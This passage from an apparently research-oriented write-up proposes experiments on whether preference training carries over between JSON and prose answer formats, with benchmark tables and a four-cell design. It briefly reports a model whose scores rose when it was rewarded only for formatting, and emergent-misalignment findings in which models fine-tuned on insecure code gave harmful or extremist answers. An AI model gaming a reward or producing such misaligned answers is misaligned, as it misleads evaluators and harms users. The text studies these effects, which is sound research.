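Rejected: Reason: She is about to sign a lease. Answer: yes
```

The words about the lease follow `{"reason": "` in one answer and `Reason:` in the other, so the model gives them different probabilities. If these words count towards the loss, training could make them less probable in prose. Masking them means that only the braces, field names and labels affect the loss directly. The model's other answers can still change, because the model uses the same parameters to predict every token.

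The next table shows test scores in per cent before and after the formatting stage.

| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 65.76 | 67.67 | +1.91 |
| CMATH | 95.26 | 95.63 | +0.37 |
| MATH | 80.16 | 80.62 | +0.46 |
| Chinese middle school, 2024 | 70.30 | 73.27 | +2.97 |
| GaoKao | 57.14 | 63.74 | +6.60 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.41 | 44.89 | +1.48 |
| Minerva Math | 40.07 | 41.18 | +1.11 |

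Every score rose, by an average of about 2 points. The paper attributes this to fewer penalties for formatting errors, which is plausible because the training pairs didn't differ in reasoning. But it didn't re-score the outputs with a second extractor, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from formatting. The largest change, 6.6 points on GaoKao, may also come from only six answers, since the reported percentages fit a test of 91 questions.

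Format-only training could also serve as a control in alignment research. A researcher could train one copy of a model on pairs that differ in both candour and format, and a second copy on pairs that differ only in format. If the measured rate of candour rises in both copies, the increase in the first is not due entirely to the training on candour.

Reinforcement learning provides a precedent. Lyu reports that Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B merely for putting something in a box. Its MATH-500 score rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers.

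### Testing one trained model in two formats

*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* tested its trained models both with free-form reasoning followed by a JSON action and with everything, including the reasoning, in JSON. The task is to identify an everyday object, and the part of it, that could solve a practical problem shown in a picture. In both formats, an answer counts as correct only if it names the right object and the right part.

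The table shows the share of 333 tasks solved by two Qwen3-VL models before and after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Model | Before training | After training, free reasoning | After training, pure JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 15.6% | 41.7% | 38.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | 19.2% | 39.3% | 34.5% |

The trained models did much better than the originals under either prompt, so the gain doesn't depend on free reasoning outside the JSON object. They solved 11 and 16 fewer tasks when answering in pure JSON, a modest loss compared with the total improvement.

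The comparison lacks a proper baseline for JSON. The paper's tables list identical results for the untrained models under both prompts, including the average number of turns to three decimal places, so the researchers apparently didn't rerun the untrained models with the pure-JSON prompt. If the untrained 8-billion-parameter model had scored 15% in pure JSON, its gain from training would be about the same as with free reasoning, but if it had scored 19%, the gain would be about 5 points smaller.

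With supervised fine-tuning alone, the smaller model solved 20.4% of tasks with free reasoning and 25.2% with the pure-JSON prompt, while the larger model's score fell from 27.3% to 23.4%. A researcher who tested only one model or one training method could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the effect of format.

### The four-cell check

The most thorough check is to train one copy of a model in each format and test each copy in both. For advice like the answer about the friend's business plan, a researcher could start with preference pairs in prose that all favour candid answers, then make a second version with the same advice and reasons in JSON. The researcher would then ask each copy new questions, once in free form and once with the light schema.

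The same scorer should label every answer. A program can remove the braces and field names from the JSON answers, so that the judge model's input is ordinary text in all four cells. The input shouldn't identify which model wrote the answer. The researcher also has to test the untrained model in both formats, because each gain is the trained model's score minus the untrained model's score in the same test format.

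Suppose the untrained model recommends candour in 40% of answers in either format. The table shows five invented patterns after training, in per cent.

| Pattern | Prose training, prose test | Prose training, JSON test | JSON training, prose test | JSON training, JSON test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General learning | 65 | 64 | 64 | 65 |
| Format-bound learning | 65 | 42 | 41 | 65 |
| One-way transfer | 65 | 63 | 45 | 65 |
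| Weak JSON data | 65 | 64 | 42 | 41 |
| Test-format effect | 42 | 65 | 41 | 65 |

**General learning** means the model learned the behaviour and shows it in both formats. The developer can then choose a training format for other reasons, such as cost.

**Format-bound learning** means that each copy of the model changed its behaviour only in the format of its own training data. Testing in that format alone would make the training look successful, even though users of the other format would see almost no change.

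**One-way transfer** means that prose training carries over to JSON but JSON training mostly doesn't carry over to prose. JSON training might still suit a tool that returns only JSON, but it would be a poor way to change how a chat assistant behaves.

If JSON training fails even on JSON questions, the JSON training data is weak. Converting the answers to JSON may have removed the details that made one answer better than the other.

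A **test-format effect** means that both copies improved only on the JSON test. Training may have made them choose "yes" more often from a list, while they still hedge in prose. Or the scorer may read the trained models' JSON answers differently. To check the scoring, the researcher can re-score the stored answers with a second scorer and read a sample by hand. If the gain disappears, it came from the scoring.

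A single number can summarize how much it matters that the training and test formats match. Let *g<sub>PJ</sub>* be the gain from prose training on the JSON test, and name the other three gains in the same way. The matching effect is

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(g_{PP} + g_{JJ}) - (g_{PJ} + g_{JP})\right]$$

For format-bound learning, the gains are 25, 2, 1 and 25 points in the order of the table, so *M* is (50 − 3)/2 = 23.5. *M* is 11 for one-way transfer and 1 for general learning. It is also close to zero for weak JSON data and for a test-format effect, so the researcher has to look at the four separate gains to tell these last three cases apart.

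Each existing study covers part of this design. Li and colleagues trained models in both formats but didn't report results for the same logic problems in both test formats. Dubiński and colleagues varied the test format but not the format of the insecure code. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* trained and tested models in both JSON and XML, but measured whether they followed the requested format, not whether a value or a safety behaviour carried over.

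Before interpreting the four gains, the researcher should compare the share of answers the scorer could label in each cell. Lyu accepted a comparison if the fixed extractor found an answer in at least half of each model's outputs and the two shares differed by no more than 20 points. That 20-point limit is too loose when the expected gain is 10 or 20 points. In the MMLU pilot, a 21-point gap in the share of readable answers accounted for nearly all of a 12.4-point gain.

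Each format needs several training runs because results can vary widely with the random seed. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models trained in the same way with different seeds gave their name as Hitler between 0% and 90% of the time under the same prompt. The test questions also need several wordings. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that adding a few random tokens to a question could change a trained model's average harmfulness score by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale. Using three seeds for each of the two formats would take six training runs, and testing several wordings of each question would add little compute by comparison.

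A result of zero in one cell needs an upper bound when the behaviour is rare and serious. If none of *n* independent answers shows the behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. With 800 clean answers, that is 0.375%, just below the 0.41% that Dubiński and colleagues found after chat training. Most of the misaligned answers they found came from two of the eight questions, so adding new questions would probably reveal more than repeating the same ones.
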